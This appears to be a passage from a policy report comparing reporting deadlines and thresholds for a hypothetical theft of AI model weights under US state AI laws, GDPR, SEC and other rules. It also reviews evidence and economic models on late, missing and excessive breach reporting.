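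The three state AI laws require no report. The theft has not killed or injured anyone, and no model has deceived its developer. The remaining category, harm from a catastrophic risk, does not apply either. The act's billion-dollar test counts intangible property, and the company might value its weights above that amount, but the test applies only when the model itself does something on the statute's list. Here a person stole the weights and the model did nothing. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions, as does the Illinois text that Morrison Foerster reproduces.

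The company could voluntarily report the theft to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the report might become public. SB 53 exempts "a report of a critical safety incident" from the public records law, but this theft is not a critical safety incident. Other exemptions, such as those for trade secrets, might protect the report. SB 53 encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below the computing threshold, but it does not similarly encourage frontier developers to report thefts that have not yet injured anyone.

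Two earlier bills had a lower threshold. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered theft of model weights if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*). Its deadline was 72 hours after learning of the incident, or of facts supporting a reasonable belief that one had occurred, and New York and Illinois later used the same formula. Under SB 1047, this theft would have been reportable by Saturday if it met that risk test. New York's original bill also covered events that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. New York's negotiators kept the 72-hour deadline but dropped the lower threshold, which would have covered this theft.

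### The same theft, with an injury

Now suppose that on Tuesday the thieves use the copied model to attack a hospital, and an equipment failure injures a patient. By Wednesday at 09:00, the hospital's investigators give the developer good evidence of the connection. Real investigators would almost never work that fast, but this assumption starts the clock at the same time in both runs.

The theft has now resulted in bodily injury, and all three state AI laws apply. New York and Illinois require a report by Saturday 6 March at 09:00. Both states have general statutes that move some weekend deadlines to the next business day, so a company might argue for Monday. But it is doubtful that those statutes cover a limit counted in hours, so Saturday is the safer deadline to meet. California's 15 days end on Thursday 18 March. If the thieves still have access to hospital systems and other patients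 are in danger, each state also requires notice to an appropriate authority within 24 hours, by Thursday 4 March at 09:00.

| Rule | Clock start in this case | Due, theft only | Due, theft and injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws, notice of imminent danger | Wednesday 3 March, 09:00 | None | Thursday 4 March, 09:00, if others are in danger |
| New York RAISE Act | Wednesday 3 March, 09:00 | None | Saturday 6 March, 09:00 |
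| Illinois SB 315 | Wednesday 3 March, 09:00 | None | Saturday 6 March, 09:00 |
| California SB 53 | Wednesday 3 March | None | Thursday 18 March |
| GDPR | Wednesday 3 March, 09:00 | Saturday 6 March, 09:00 | Same |
| CIRCIA, if in force | Wednesday 3 March, 09:00, at the latest | Saturday 6 March, 09:00, at the latest | Same |
| EU Code of Practice | Wednesday 3 March | Monday 8 March | Same |
| SEC Item 1.05 | Friday 5 March | Thursday 11 March | Same |
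| California breach law | Wednesday 3 March | Friday 2 April | Same |

The injury triggers three new reports, or more if others are in danger, and doesn't change the existing deadlines. The Code allows 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health, but the five-day limit for reporting the breach still comes first. In the theft-only column, the length of the state windows makes no difference. California would have received no report even if its 15-day deadline had been shorter.

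The injury in this example also comes to light much sooner than it probably would in practice. A developer can search its logs to see how customers use its model, but those logs don't record what a thief does with a stolen copy on other computers. The developer would have to learn of the misuse from a victim or the police, and someone would have to recognise the model.

If the patient's injury came later and the developer learned of the connection on Wednesday 24 March at 09:00, New York's and Illinois's reports would be due on Saturday 27 March. California's would be due on Thursday 8 April, 36 days after the company confirmed the theft. The developer would not break any state AI law by waiting until these deadlines to report.

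Hochul's memo addressed part of this difficulty by saying that a report about a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. The enacted reporting section does not say this, but a developer could presumably explain those limits in the short statement that the form requires.

### If the investigation takes two weeks longer

In a further variation on the case with the injury, the company puts too few people on Monday's alert, and nobody confirms the theft or learns of the patient until 09:00 on Wednesday 17 March. On Friday, executives decide that the incident is material. If every authority accepted those dates, the reports to New York, Illinois and the Irish commission would be due on Saturday 20 March, the Code report on Monday 22 March, the SEC filing on Thursday 25 March and California's report on Thursday 1 April.

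With the slower investigation, New York would receive the report on 20 March under its 72-hour window, two days later than California would have received it under its 15-day window with the faster investigation (by 18 March). The 14-day delay in finding out what happened outweighs the 12-day difference between the two windows.

Whether the authorities would accept the later dates depends on the rule and on what evidence the company had during those two weeks. If its own staff had seen the evidence and failed to pass it on, the Irish commission could apply its reasoning from the Twitter case. CISA could object that the analysis took days instead of hours. Under the New York and Illinois laws, the state would have to show that the developer had already learned enough facts to support a reasonable belief, and an alert that nobody examined may not meet that standard. California's attorney general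 would have to argue over the meaning of "discovering".

To make any of these arguments, an official must first find out when the company knew. The GDPR helps by requiring companies to explain late notices and keep an internal record of breaches. The Code addresses a related problem. According to one of its recitals, relevant information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time a company becomes aware of an incident, so signatories agree to track and document it in advance. The American state laws require much less. A report to California, New York or Illinois must give the date of the incident but not the date the developer discovered it, so an official cannot tell from the report alone whether it arrived on time.

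## Do organisations report breaches, and do they report on time?

About three in five breach reports to the United Kingdom's data protection regulator arrive within the legal deadline of 72 hours, and that share changed little between 2019 and early 2024. The number of breaches that organisations never report is much harder to establish. Researchers have estimated it from surveys and from attacks that outsiders later exposed, and economists have modelled what a company gains by not reporting.

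### Three kinds of delay

Suppose an intruder enters a company's network on 1 January, staff find the intrusion on 1 June, and the company tells its regulator on 10 June. Detection took 151 days and reporting took nine. If the law requires a report within 72 hours of detection, the company is six days late. It can be penalised only for those six days, although a newspaper would probably describe a breach that stayed hidden for more than five months.

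Many published figures measure the whole period from breach to notification, so they can't show how many companies missed a deadline that runs from discovery. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2026), a consumer group that supported California's new 30-day limit, looked at California notices from 2020 to 2025 that give both a breach date and a notification date. Only about 10 percent would have met a 30-day deadline counted from the breach. That is a fair measure of how old a breach is when customers learn of it. But California's limit runs from discovery, so a company that found a six-month-old intrusion and wrote to its customers the next day would meet the limit and still be counted in the other 90 percent.

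Research described in UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis* measures the time from breach to disclosure, so it doesn't separate slow detection from slow reporting. Companies disclosed 90 percent of breaches affecting fewer than 250 people within a year, while larger breaches took up to 18 months to reach a similar level. The article suggests that attackers who go after large datasets may hide better, which would delay detection. Large breaches may also take longer to investigate, which would delay reporting.

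The US health department publishes a list of health data breaches affecting 500 or more people. The list gives the date each report arrived but not the date of discovery, so readers can't tell which hospitals missed the 60-day limit.

### What the British figures show

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) publishes data on how long organisations took to report breaches. The UK kept the GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline when it left the EU, so the figures are a reasonable guide to how the deadline works in practice.

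*More than one third of personal data breaches reported late to ICO*, an analysis of the dataset by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in late 2022, counted 32,541 reports since 2019. Organisations filed 37 percent of them, or roughly 12,000, after the 72-hour deadline. In the first quarter of 2024 the ICO received 2,970 reports, and 62 percent met the deadline, according to another law firm, Chubb Bulleid. That is close to the 63 percent filed on time in the earlier period, so organisations didn't get noticeably faster despite having several years to get used to the rule.

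Only 19 percent of UK breach reports in 2023 were made within a day, according to Beyond Encryption, which sells email security and so has an interest in the subject. If a 24-hour limit had applied that year and organisations had reported no faster, about four in five reports would have been late, though some organisations would surely have sped up.

Some of the reports that missed the 72-hour limit may have been lawful, as Mishcon de Reya points out, because the GDPR asks for a report within that time only "where feasible". The ICO also warns that the way it enters data changes over time, which is another reason to treat the figures with some care.

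In the first quarter of 2024, 73 percent of the incidents involved no cyberattack, the most common type was an email sent to the wrong person, and half affected fewer than ten people. Staff can usually understand a misdirected email within an hour, so technical difficulty can't explain all the late reports. Some are probably late because people don't realise that the mistake is a breach, or because managers take days to decide whether it carries any risk. Complex intrusions might take longer still, and the overall percentage isn't much evidence about those cases.

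The dataset also leaves out every organisation that should have reported and didn't. If organisations reported only half of all reportable breaches, the share reported on time would be 31 percent instead of 62.

### Attacks that companies kept quiet

*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compares attacks that listed American companies disclosed themselves with attacks that they withheld and outside sources later discovered. It measures how the companies' share prices changed in the month the news came out.

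Amir and colleagues found that companies that had disclosed an attack lost about 0.7 percent of their value, while those that had withheld one lost about 3.6 percent. They conclude that managers tend to disclose the milder attacks and withhold the severe ones. They estimate that managers disclose an attack when investors already see about a 40 percent chance that one has happened. They advised regulators to consider tighter disclosure rules.

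The gap of 2.9 percentage points may overstate the difference in severity, because investors may also have marked companies down for hiding the attacks. The sample of withheld attacks also includes only those that were later discovered. Attacks that stayed secret might be worse, or too trivial for journalists or researchers to pursue. The study is good evidence that companies under-report attacks and are more likely to withhold serious ones, but it can't show how many go unreported.

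Withholding news of an attack was not always illegal. The study predates the SEC's 2023 disclosure rule, and companies then had more room to decide that investors didn't need to know. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) later examined whether managers traded their own company's shares before an attack became public, and found significant trading where the company was withholding the news. Managers were less likely to trade ahead of disclosure where state law clearly required the company to report, and more likely where the threshold left more to their judgement. This suggests that clear thresholds affect conduct, although their study measured trading and not reporting.

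### What organisations tell a survey

Surveys ask victims directly, so researchers don't have to find hidden attacks themselves. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), by the UK's technology department (DSIT), covered 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025. In the previous 12 months, 43 percent of businesses and 28 percent of charities had identified a breach or attack. Of those, 40 percent of businesses and 36 percent of charities reported their most disruptive one to someone outside the organisation.

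Most of these incidents met no reporting threshold, so the 60 percent of businesses that didn't report were not all breaking the law. Phishing was the most disruptive attack for 69 percent of the organisations affected, and the median cost of the worst incident was zero. Among the businesses that didn't report, 72 percent thought the incident wasn't significant enough, and they were probably often right.

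One in ten businesses that did not report a breach said they did not know whom to tell, and one in twenty thought reporting would make no difference. Only 32 percent of all businesses had guidance on when to report an incident externally. In interviews, organisations often described using their own informal tests to decide what to report. One small charity that had paid a fraudulent invoice did not know it was supposed to tell anyone.

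Businesses that did report mostly told people who could stop the loss. Excluding those that told only their IT supplier or parent company, 26 percent informed a bank or card company and 2 percent informed the ICO. Among charities, 16 percent informed the ICO. Only 204 businesses and 91 charities answered this question, so the 2 percent represents about four businesses, too few to support a firm conclusion.

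The survey misses intrusions that organisations have not noticed, and may miss those they have concealed. DSIT gives the same caution about hidden attacks. An outsider cannot tell ignorance from concealment, and the main economic model of breach reporting centres on this difficulty.

### Laube and Böhme's model

Laube and Böhme (2015) used a model of two identical firms and a regulator to study when a law that makes firms report breaches to an authority leaves society better off. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* was presented at a workshop and published in the *Journal of Cybersecurity* in 2016.

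1. **Each firm decides how much to spend on security.** The model sets the direct cost of a breach at 1 and measures everything else against it. If a firm spends x, its own chance of a breach is 20 to the power of minus x. A firm that spends nothing is certain to suffer one. Spending a tenth of the cost of a breach cuts the chance to about 74 percent, and spending half of it cuts the chance to about 22 percent.
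2. **Breaches spread.** The two firms' systems are connected, so weak security at one raises the risk at the other. A firm bears the full cost of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, and therefore spends too little.
3. **The firm may or may not notice.** Laube and Böhme assume that monitoring misses 20 percent of breaches, based on a test in which the best detection systems caught about 80 percent.
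4. **A firm that notices decides whether to report.** Reporting has a disclosure cost, D, made up of paperwork and any damage to its reputation. The authority uses the report to warn the other firm, which makes breaches less likely to spread. The firm that filed the report gets none of this benefit.
5. **The regulator audits some of the firms that did not report.** It picks them at random, with probability a, and an audit always finds a breach if there was one. The firm then pays the disclosure cost after all, plus a sanction, S.

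Without audits, a firm with any disclosure cost at all stays silent, however large the sanction, because nobody will ever impose it. With audits, a firm that knows of a breach compares two sums. Reporting costs D for certain. Silence costs a × (D + S) on average. The firm reports if D is no greater than the second sum, which means that the chance of an audit must be at least

D / (D + S).

If the sanction equals the disclosure cost, the regulator has to audit half of all firms that report no breach. Laube and Böhme apply this to Germany, which had about 80,000 firms with more than 50 employees in 2012, so the regulator would have to carry out about 40,000 audits in each period. With a sanction ten times the disclosure cost, the required share falls to one in eleven, or about 7,300 audits.

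Bigger sanctions, though they look like the cheap solution, would also fall on the 20 percent of breached firms in the model that noticed nothing. An audit reveals the breach but not whether the firm knew about it, so these firms face the same audits and the same sanction as firms that hid a breach. Since they can't report a breach they haven't seen, a bigger penalty can only push them to spend more on security, possibly more than is worthwhile for society.

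Laube and Böhme don't dwell on it, but the formula implies that when the regulator audits just enough to make firms report, the average cost of silence equals D whatever the sanction. Raising S tenfold and cutting audits to match leaves the ignorant firms no worse off on average, but fewer of them pay, and those that do pay far more. A regulator that penalises one careless firm heavily while hundreds like it escape will find that hard to defend in court or in public. If it raises the sanction without cutting audits, the ignorant firms also pay more on average.

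Laube and Böhme conclude that mandatory reporting helps when breaches spread easily, disclosure costs are low, firms detect most breaches and the authority is good at turning reports into useful warnings. They say that evidence is lacking that authorities can do this, and that such laws are questionable if they can't. Their companion paper, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015), looked at detection and prevention spending separately and found that firms under a reporting duty spent too much on detection and too little on prevention.

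The model is more pessimistic than it needs to be. It counts fines as a loss to society, although the state can spend the money. It also underestimates how often investigators can tell concealment from ignorance by reading emails and internal tickets, as Ireland's regulator did in the Twitter case. The model fits best where a company writes little down, or where officials have no routine power to inspect its records.

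### What late and missing reports have cost

The cases below are among the best-known penalties for late or missing notice in Europe and the United States. In the delay column, "late" means past a fixed legal deadline. For entries not marked "late", either the law at the time set no number of days, or the figure is the whole time from when the organisation knew of the breach to when it gave notice.

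| Organisation | What happened | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking.com | Criminals tricked hotel staff into giving up log-in details and reached data on more than 4,000 guests | Learned on 13 January 2019, told the Dutch authority on 7 February: 22 days late | €475,000 fine, announced March 2021 |
| Presence Health, an Illinois hospital group | Lost paper operating-room schedules for 836 patients | Discovered on 22 October 2013, told the health department on 31 January 2014: 41 days late | $475,000 settlement, January 2017 |
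| Yahoo | Hackers stole data on hundreds of millions of accounts | Security staff knew in December 2014, investors heard in September 2016 | $35 million penalty from the SEC, April 2018 |
| Uber | Hackers took data on 57 million riders and drivers | About a year, from November 2016 to November 2017 | $148 million to all 50 states and Washington DC, September 2018 |
| Carnival, the cruise company | Intruders reached staff email accounts holding passport, payment and health details | Ten months before it notified people | $1.25 million to 46 state attorneys general, June 2022 |
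| Intercontinental Exchange, owner of the New York Stock Exchange | An intruder placed malicious code on a device used for remote access | Had to tell the SEC immediately, but took four days to assess the intrusion without doing so | $10 million penalty, May 2024 |
| Residential Mortgage Services | An intruder got into an employee's email in 2019 | Never reported; New York's financial regulator found it during a 2020 examination | $1.5 million, March 2021 |
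| Healthplex, a dental insurance administrator | A phishing attack exposed an employee's mailbox | More than four months, against a 72-hour window | $2 million to New York's financial regulator, August 2025 |

Daily Journal's *California data breach law tightens with 30-day deadline, raises stakes for companies* cites the Carnival cruise settlement as a warning that delay can be costly. The sum was modest for a company of Carnival's size, though, and was split among 46 states. New York's Department of Financial Services fined Carnival a further $5 million the same month, but that fine covered several incidents and penalised security failings as well as late notice.

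Booking.com and Presence Health are the clearest cases of a penalty for lateness alone. Neither tried to hide the event permanently. The Dutch authority objected only to Booking.com's 22-day delay in reporting. It could in principle have fined the company up to 2 percent of its group's turnover, or around $300 million based on 2019 revenue of about $15 billion. The actual fine was less than one five-hundredth of that.

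Intercontinental Exchange received a much higher penalty for a much shorter delay. The SEC requires stock exchanges to report an intrusion immediately unless they decide at once that its effect is negligible. The company was penalised because it took four days to reach that conclusion. SEC staff contacted the company before it had reported the intrusion, and its staff did not tell the compliance officers of its subsidiaries for several days.

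The New York penalties also covered other faults, such as Healthplex's lack of multi-factor authentication, so we can't tell how much of each was for late reporting. The Residential Mortgage Services case is the nearest real example of Laube and Böhme's audit. A routine examination found a breach that the company hadn't reported, and the department penalised the company. The department can examine any lender it licenses. Most data protection authorities also have the legal power to inspect companies, but they oversee far too many to supervise them in this way.

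Yahoo and Uber both concealed breaches. The SEC charged Yahoo with misleading investors because the company's filings had described breaches only as a risk that might occur. The delay had already led Verizon, which was buying Yahoo's main business when the news broke, to cut its price by $350 million, ten times the SEC's penalty.

Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, learned of a data theft while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating an earlier breach at the company. The hackers received $100,000 through a programme for researchers who report flaws, and signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. A San Francisco jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022 of obstructing the commission's investigation and concealing a felony. In May 2023 a judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

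Sullivan was convicted because he hid the theft from officials who were asking about that subject. He was not tried under a breach law, so it is misleading to describe the case, as companies sometimes do, as a criminal conviction for failing to report a breach. A security chief who merely files late faces nothing similar. Still, the case gave executives a personal reason to put their doubts about an incident in writing and send them to the lawyers.

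### Were the penalties large enough?

The ICO almost certainly does not fine organisations for ordinary lateness. Mishcon de Reya found that it had never fined anyone for a late notification under the GDPR rules, despite roughly 12,000 late reports. The ICO later took a firmer line in at least one case. In April 2025 it fined DPP Law, a firm of solicitors, £60,000 after a cyberattack, and listed the firm's 43-day delay in reporting among its failings. DPP knew about the attack but had not thought that losing access to its data counted as a personal data breach. A fine can at least make other firms aware that it does.

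It is unclear whether fines would have made reports faster. The share of reports made on time in Britain stayed flat while there was almost no penalty for lateness, but there is no comparable series from a country that punished lateness regularly. Leniency may also bring in reports that would otherwise never be made. A company that realises on day ten that it should have reported will be more willing to do so if it expects an email from the regulator rather than a fine. If regulators fined late reports heavily without doing more to find companies that don't report, companies could be better off not reporting at all.

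The model's formula gives a rough way to judge the new AI penalties. Under California's $1 million maximum, a developer that expected a report to cost it $9 million, in lawyers, lost business and attention from officials, would do better financially to stay silent unless it thought the chance of being caught was at least 90 percent. With the same disclosure cost and the EU's maximum of €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the chance would need to be only about 1.5 percent. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and California keeps its reports confidential, which should hold the disclosure cost down. Developers also have reputations to protect. But the California figure gives no reason to expect the fine itself to do much to make developers report.

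Disclosure duties can change what companies do before any breach happens. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* (Ashraf and Sunder, 2023) argues that state breach laws encouraged managers to take real steps to reduce their companies' exposure to cyber risk, which benefited shareholders. If so, the threat of having to disclose a breach publicly may influence companies more than the threat of a fine for reporting it late.

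### Do breach laws reduce identity theft?

US states adopted breach laws in different years, so researchers can test the laws' effect on identity theft by comparing states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used this method and estimated that the laws cut identity theft by about 6.1 percent. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) cites this estimate as the main early result.

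Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, repeated the analysis over a longer period, from 2005 to 2019, using Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's records of breaches and Federal Trade Commission figures on identity theft and fraud. Neither the number of breaches nor the number of records exposed fell after states passed their laws. Identity theft fell significantly from 2005 to 2010, in line with the 2011 finding, but did not change significantly over the full 15 years. The results were similar for different kinds of breach and different kinds of law.

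Kesari thinks that treating all these laws as one thing hides the useful parts. He took individual provisions and compared each state that adopted one with a "synthetic" state, a weighted blend of other states whose identity theft reports had followed a similar path beforehand. His estimates differ a good deal from one provision to another:

| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
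|---|---|
| Firms must notify a state regulator | About 10 percent lower |
| Duty to notify extends to encrypted data | About 10 percent lower |
| Basic duty to notify the people affected, or a right for them to sue | About 3 to 5 percent lower |
| Firms must notify even when they judge the risk of harm to be low | About 5 percent higher |

The two studies reach different conclusions about whether the type of law matters, and neither can settle the question because of problems with their data. A breach law applies according to where customers live, so once California had one, any national company with Californian customers had to prepare for it. People in other states may have gained some of the benefit, which would make the laws look less effective than they are. Disclosure laws also put more breaches on record, which could hide a real fall in the number of breaches.

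Identity theft figures are counts of complaints to a federal agency. A person who gets a letter about a breach may check their bank statements, find an old fraud and complain about it, so notices might raise the count even if identity theft doesn't increase. This could explain part of the 5 percent increase Kesari found for low-risk breaches. Excess reporting might also lead people to ignore the letters.

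On balance, the evidence supports a small benefit in the early years but is unclear about the later years. The regulator result is the most relevant to AI rules because those rules send reports to government. Kesari argues that regulators matter because they investigate breaches and recover money for consumers. If he is right, an office that files reports without acting on them should not expect the same result.

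### Fixed deadlines and the date of discovery

These studies tested rules on who must be notified and for which kinds of breach, not how many days a company has to report. The closest thing to a test of fixed deadlines is *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* (Lin and She, 2025), which examined whether companies misstate the date they discovered an incident so that a late report looks punctual.

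One study examined 250 material incidents at listed companies between 2010 and 2021 for which the company had given a discovery date. Outsiders cannot see the true date, so the study looked at share sales by company insiders in the 45 trading days before and after the stated one. Sales rose sharply in the ten days before the stated date, then returned to normal. About 24 percent of the incidents had such extra sales, worth about $1 million on average. Similar companies that had never had an incident showed no matching rise. By selling early, the insiders avoided a loss of 4.8 percent over the following 180 days.

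The pattern was stronger when the incident was severe and when the company faced more pressure to meet a deadline. It was weaker at companies with strong internal controls or a high risk of being sued. Suspect companies also tended to file close to the deadline and to give fuller accounts of their repairs. Lin and She infer that some managers move the discovery date to gain time for repairs.

The evidence is indirect, as the researchers acknowledge. An executive might sell shares because of an early alert, before anyone had confirmed a breach, and the company might then honestly report the date of confirmation. Under the GDPR's test of awareness, that later date could even be the correct one. In that case, the executive would have traded on private information without the company lying to the regulator. This explanation does not account as easily for the link with deadline pressure, because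 an honest company's date of confirmation should not depend on how soon its report is due.

If Lin and She are right, some reports that look punctual in official data were late, and a shorter deadline would produce more of them. As remedies, they point to stronger internal controls, protection for whistleblowers and verification of the dates. California's change from an open standard to a 30-day deadline, in force since January 2026, will allow a more direct test. Researchers could compare notices from before and after the change to see whether customers hear sooner after the breach itself. Companies usually find it harder to adjust the date of the breach than the date on which they say they discovered it.

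## Do short deadlines and low thresholds produce too many reports?

A company that can't tell whether an incident qualifies may report it to be safe. If many companies do that, officials must sort through trivial reports before they get to a serious one. The record suggests that over-reporting comes more from low or unclear thresholds, and in banking possibly from fines, than from the short deadlines that critics of reporting laws often blame.

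Over-reporting covers two problems. Some reports concern events that don't meet the legal test, and clearer guidance can reduce these. Others concern minor events that meet the test because the legislature set the threshold low, and only a higher threshold will reduce those.

A short deadline can cause needless reports by leaving no time to rule an event out. A vague threshold leaves companies unsure which events to report. Heavy penalties for failing to report make filing a needless report safer than missing a required one, because reporting laws seldom punish needless reports. It should be possible to tell these causes apart. For instance, if the threshold is the problem, advice from the regulator should settle many doubtful cases without a change in the deadline or the fines.

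### Breach notices in Europe

The UK's ICO saw needless reports within months of the GDPR taking effect. In the speech *CBI Cyber Security*, Dipple-Johnstone (2018), an ICO deputy commissioner, described about 500 calls a week to the breach reporting line. In roughly a third of them, the organisation decided after talking to an officer that its breach fell below the threshold. These were phone calls, so the figure doesn't show that a third of filed notices were unnecessary.

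He said some organisations over-reported to be transparent, to manage what they saw as a risk, or because they thought the law required them to report every breach. None of these reasons involves a lack of time. Organisations did struggle with the 72-hour deadline, but he had to remind them that it does not mean 72 working hours, which would be nine working days.

He treated over-reporting as a problem of the early months. The ICO received around 14,000 breach notices between May 2018 and May 2019, according to its review of its first year under the GDPR. It received 2,970 in the first quarter of 2024, which implies a little under 12,000 a year. Organisations may have learned where the threshold lies, or some may have stopped reporting.

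In the same review, the ICO said it had closed more than 12,000 cases. About 17.5 percent required the organisation to take action, and fewer than 0.5 percent ended in an improvement plan or a fine. Notices that required no action can still be necessary. A clinic that emails test results to the wrong patient, gets the message deleted and apologises may already have done everything the regulator would ask, but the regulator can check this only if it hears about the mistake.

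The number of notices across Europe changed little for several years and then jumped. The law firm DLA Piper's annual survey of national authorities found an average of 443 a day, or about 162,000 a year (DLA Piper, 2026). The averages in the two previous surveys were 363 and 335 (DLA Piper, 2025).

The 72-hour window and the threshold didn't change, so neither explains a rise of 22 percent in one year. Total fines don't explain it either, since they were about €1.2 billion in 2025, close to the 2024 figure. Attacks may have become more common, or NIS2 and DORA may have made companies more alert to reporting duties in general.

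In its 2025 survey, DLA Piper suggested that the earlier plateau came from organisations growing wary of reporting, because a notice can bring an investigation, a fine and compensation claims. This was a guess about motives, and the next year's jump does not support it. But organisations do take a risk when they draw attention to their own failures, and that risk discourages over-reporting.

Whatever explains the rise in notices, the GDPR's low threshold accounts for many of them. The Commission's proposal to raise that threshold would probably reduce the number far more than adding 24 hours to the deadline would.

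### Early filings under Item 1.05

The SEC's rule has a much higher threshold than the GDPR, yet companies over-reported under it too. According to *Lessons Learned* (2025), the law firm Debevoise's review of the rule's first year, 17 companies had filed under Item 1.05 by 21 May 2024. Only two of them named a material impact in their first filing.

The four-day deadline didn't force the rest to file, because it starts only when a company decides that an incident is material. But across the first 26 companies, the median time from detecting an incident to filing was 4.5 business days, and nearly half filed within four. Many seem to have counted the four days from detection. About 65 percent of the 26 disclosed a disruption to their operations, which gave them another reason to file early, since customers might have noticed anyway.

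The law firm Paul Hastings examined 75 cyber incident disclosures by 48 companies and found that fewer than 10 percent described a material impact. Michelle Reed, one of the study's lead authors, attributed this to companies' worry about SEC enforcement if they failed to disclose, given the "squishiness" of the materiality threshold, according to IT Brew's *SEC cyber rule brought more disclosures in first year* (2025).

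Gerding (2024), director of the SEC division that oversees company filings, responded in *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*. He encouraged companies to use a different part of the form, such as Item 8.01, for incidents they had not judged material. He said he valued these voluntary disclosures but worried that investors would mistake minor incidents for material ones and vice versa, which would "dilute the value" of Item 1.05.

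SEC staff then sent 14 letters to companies that had filed under Item 1.05. One went to AT&T, which had reported the theft of call and text records covering nearly all its customers. The company had said it had not yet determined whether the incident would materially affect its finances. AT&T argued that an incident could be material without any material impact to describe, and the staff disagreed.

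| Filings in Debevoise's review | Up to 21 May 2024 | Rest of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies filing under Item 1.05 | 17 | 9 |
| Of those, companies naming a material impact at first | 2 | 5 |
| Companies filing under Item 8.01 during 2024 | 6 | 28 |

The improvement looks smaller by a stricter test. JD Supra's *2024 SEC Cybersecurity Rule Updates* found that only the 26th company, a restaurant business that filed on 11 December 2024, stated at the outset that an incident had materially affected both its operations and its finances.

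The shift to Item 8.01 lasted. In May 2026, Debevoise found that 29 companies had filed under Item 1.05 and 50 under Item 8.01 since the rule began, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki's *SEC cybersecurity 8-K disclosure two-year tracker* (2026). If Debevoise used the same method as in its earlier count, only three more companies filed under Item 1.05 in the almost 17 months between the two counts.

The staff statement had no legal force, and the deadline and the materiality test stayed the same. It only advised companies to report doubtful cases under Item 8.01 instead. That is fairly strong evidence that uncertainty about the threshold, more than the deadline, produced the early filings. The correction may also have gone too far. Item 8.01 is voluntary and has no four-day limit, so companies with borderline incidents now have an easier option. Most incidents reported there were never later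 found to be material, which could mean that they were minor or that nobody examined them closely.

### CISA's estimate for CIRCIA

The SEC handled a few dozen filings. CISA's 2024 proposal for CIRCIA estimated 210,525 reports from 316,244 covered organisations, assuming that reporting would run from 2026 through 2033. That is about 26,000 reports a year, or an average of one per organisation about every 12 years. CISA estimated the cost to the federal government at $1.2 billion, or roughly $5,700 per report.

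Those reports would arrive unevenly. Because the proposal sets no minimum severity for intrusions through a supplier, one compromised software update could lead to hundreds of similar reports within days, though CISA would still learn the name of another victim from each one.

In 2021 companies feared that a 24-hour deadline would produce premature reports. Since Congress settled on 72 hours, they have mainly objected to the breadth of CISA's proposed rule and its overlap with other rules. Overlapping rules produce multiple reports of the same incident without adding information. CISA argued in its proposal that technology and better procedures could manage a large volume of reports, but nobody can test that until the rule takes effect.

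### How fines can make reports useless

The best-developed theory of over-reporting comes from banking. Banks in many countries must tell the government about transactions that may be money laundering, and can be fined if they don't. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models what happens as those fines rise. The example below follows the steps of his model, using invented numbers.

Suppose 10 of every 100 transfers are laundering. A bank can check each transfer for $72, and the check is right 90 percent of the time. It flags 9 of the 10 criminal transfers and 9 of the 90 honest ones. Half of the flagged transfers are therefore criminal, compared with one in 82 of the others.

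The bank can report a transfer, which costs it $100, or say nothing. A short report can't convey how suspicious the transfer looked, so the government knows only whether the bank filed one. The government then investigates in proportion to the risk. If it investigates reported transfers hard enough to uncover laundering in 41 percent of the criminal ones, it will uncover laundering in only 1 percent of the unreported criminal ones. It fines the bank when it proves laundering that the bank failed to report, but never for reporting an honest customer.

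For any transfer, the bank compares the cost of a report with the expected cost of silence. It reports if

chance of laundering × chance of discovery × fine > cost of a report.

For a transfer with no warning, the left side is 1/82 × 1/100 × the fine, which exceeds $100 once the fine passes $820,000. By a similar calculation, the bank saves money by not running the checks at all if the fine is below $100,000. Between those two figures, it checks every transfer and reports only the suspicious ones, as the government wants.

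Above $820,000, the bank reports all 100 transfers. A reported transfer then has a 1 in 10 chance of being criminal, the same as one picked at random, so the government has to spread its effort evenly. It uncovers about 8 percent of the laundering, the same as if the bank reported nothing. When the bank reported selectively, the government uncovered 37 percent.

Takáts calls this rise and fall the "Information Laffer curve", after the curve in tax theory on which revenue falls once rates get too high. Surprisingly, the right fine is lower when laundering does more harm, because the government then investigates harder and is more likely to catch a bank that stays silent. He suggests reducing fines, giving banks with good reporting records a period free of fines, or charging banks a fee for each report. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole.

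His American evidence is consistent with the model but doesn't prove it. Fines by FinCEN, the agency that receives the reports, rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from deposit-taking banks grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, but the decline could have several causes, including investigators' other priorities after the attacks of September 2001. FinCEN provided more direct evidence in 2005, when it said it was increasingly concerned that banks saw filing more reports, suspicious or not, as the way to avoid scrutiny.

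*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) estimated the effect of on-site inspections in Italy using data on banks' reports before and after them. Banks filed more reports after inspections, especially when the authority followed up with some kind of intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Inspections are not fines, so this doesn't refute the model, but it does show that pressure to report can bring in useful information as well as noise.

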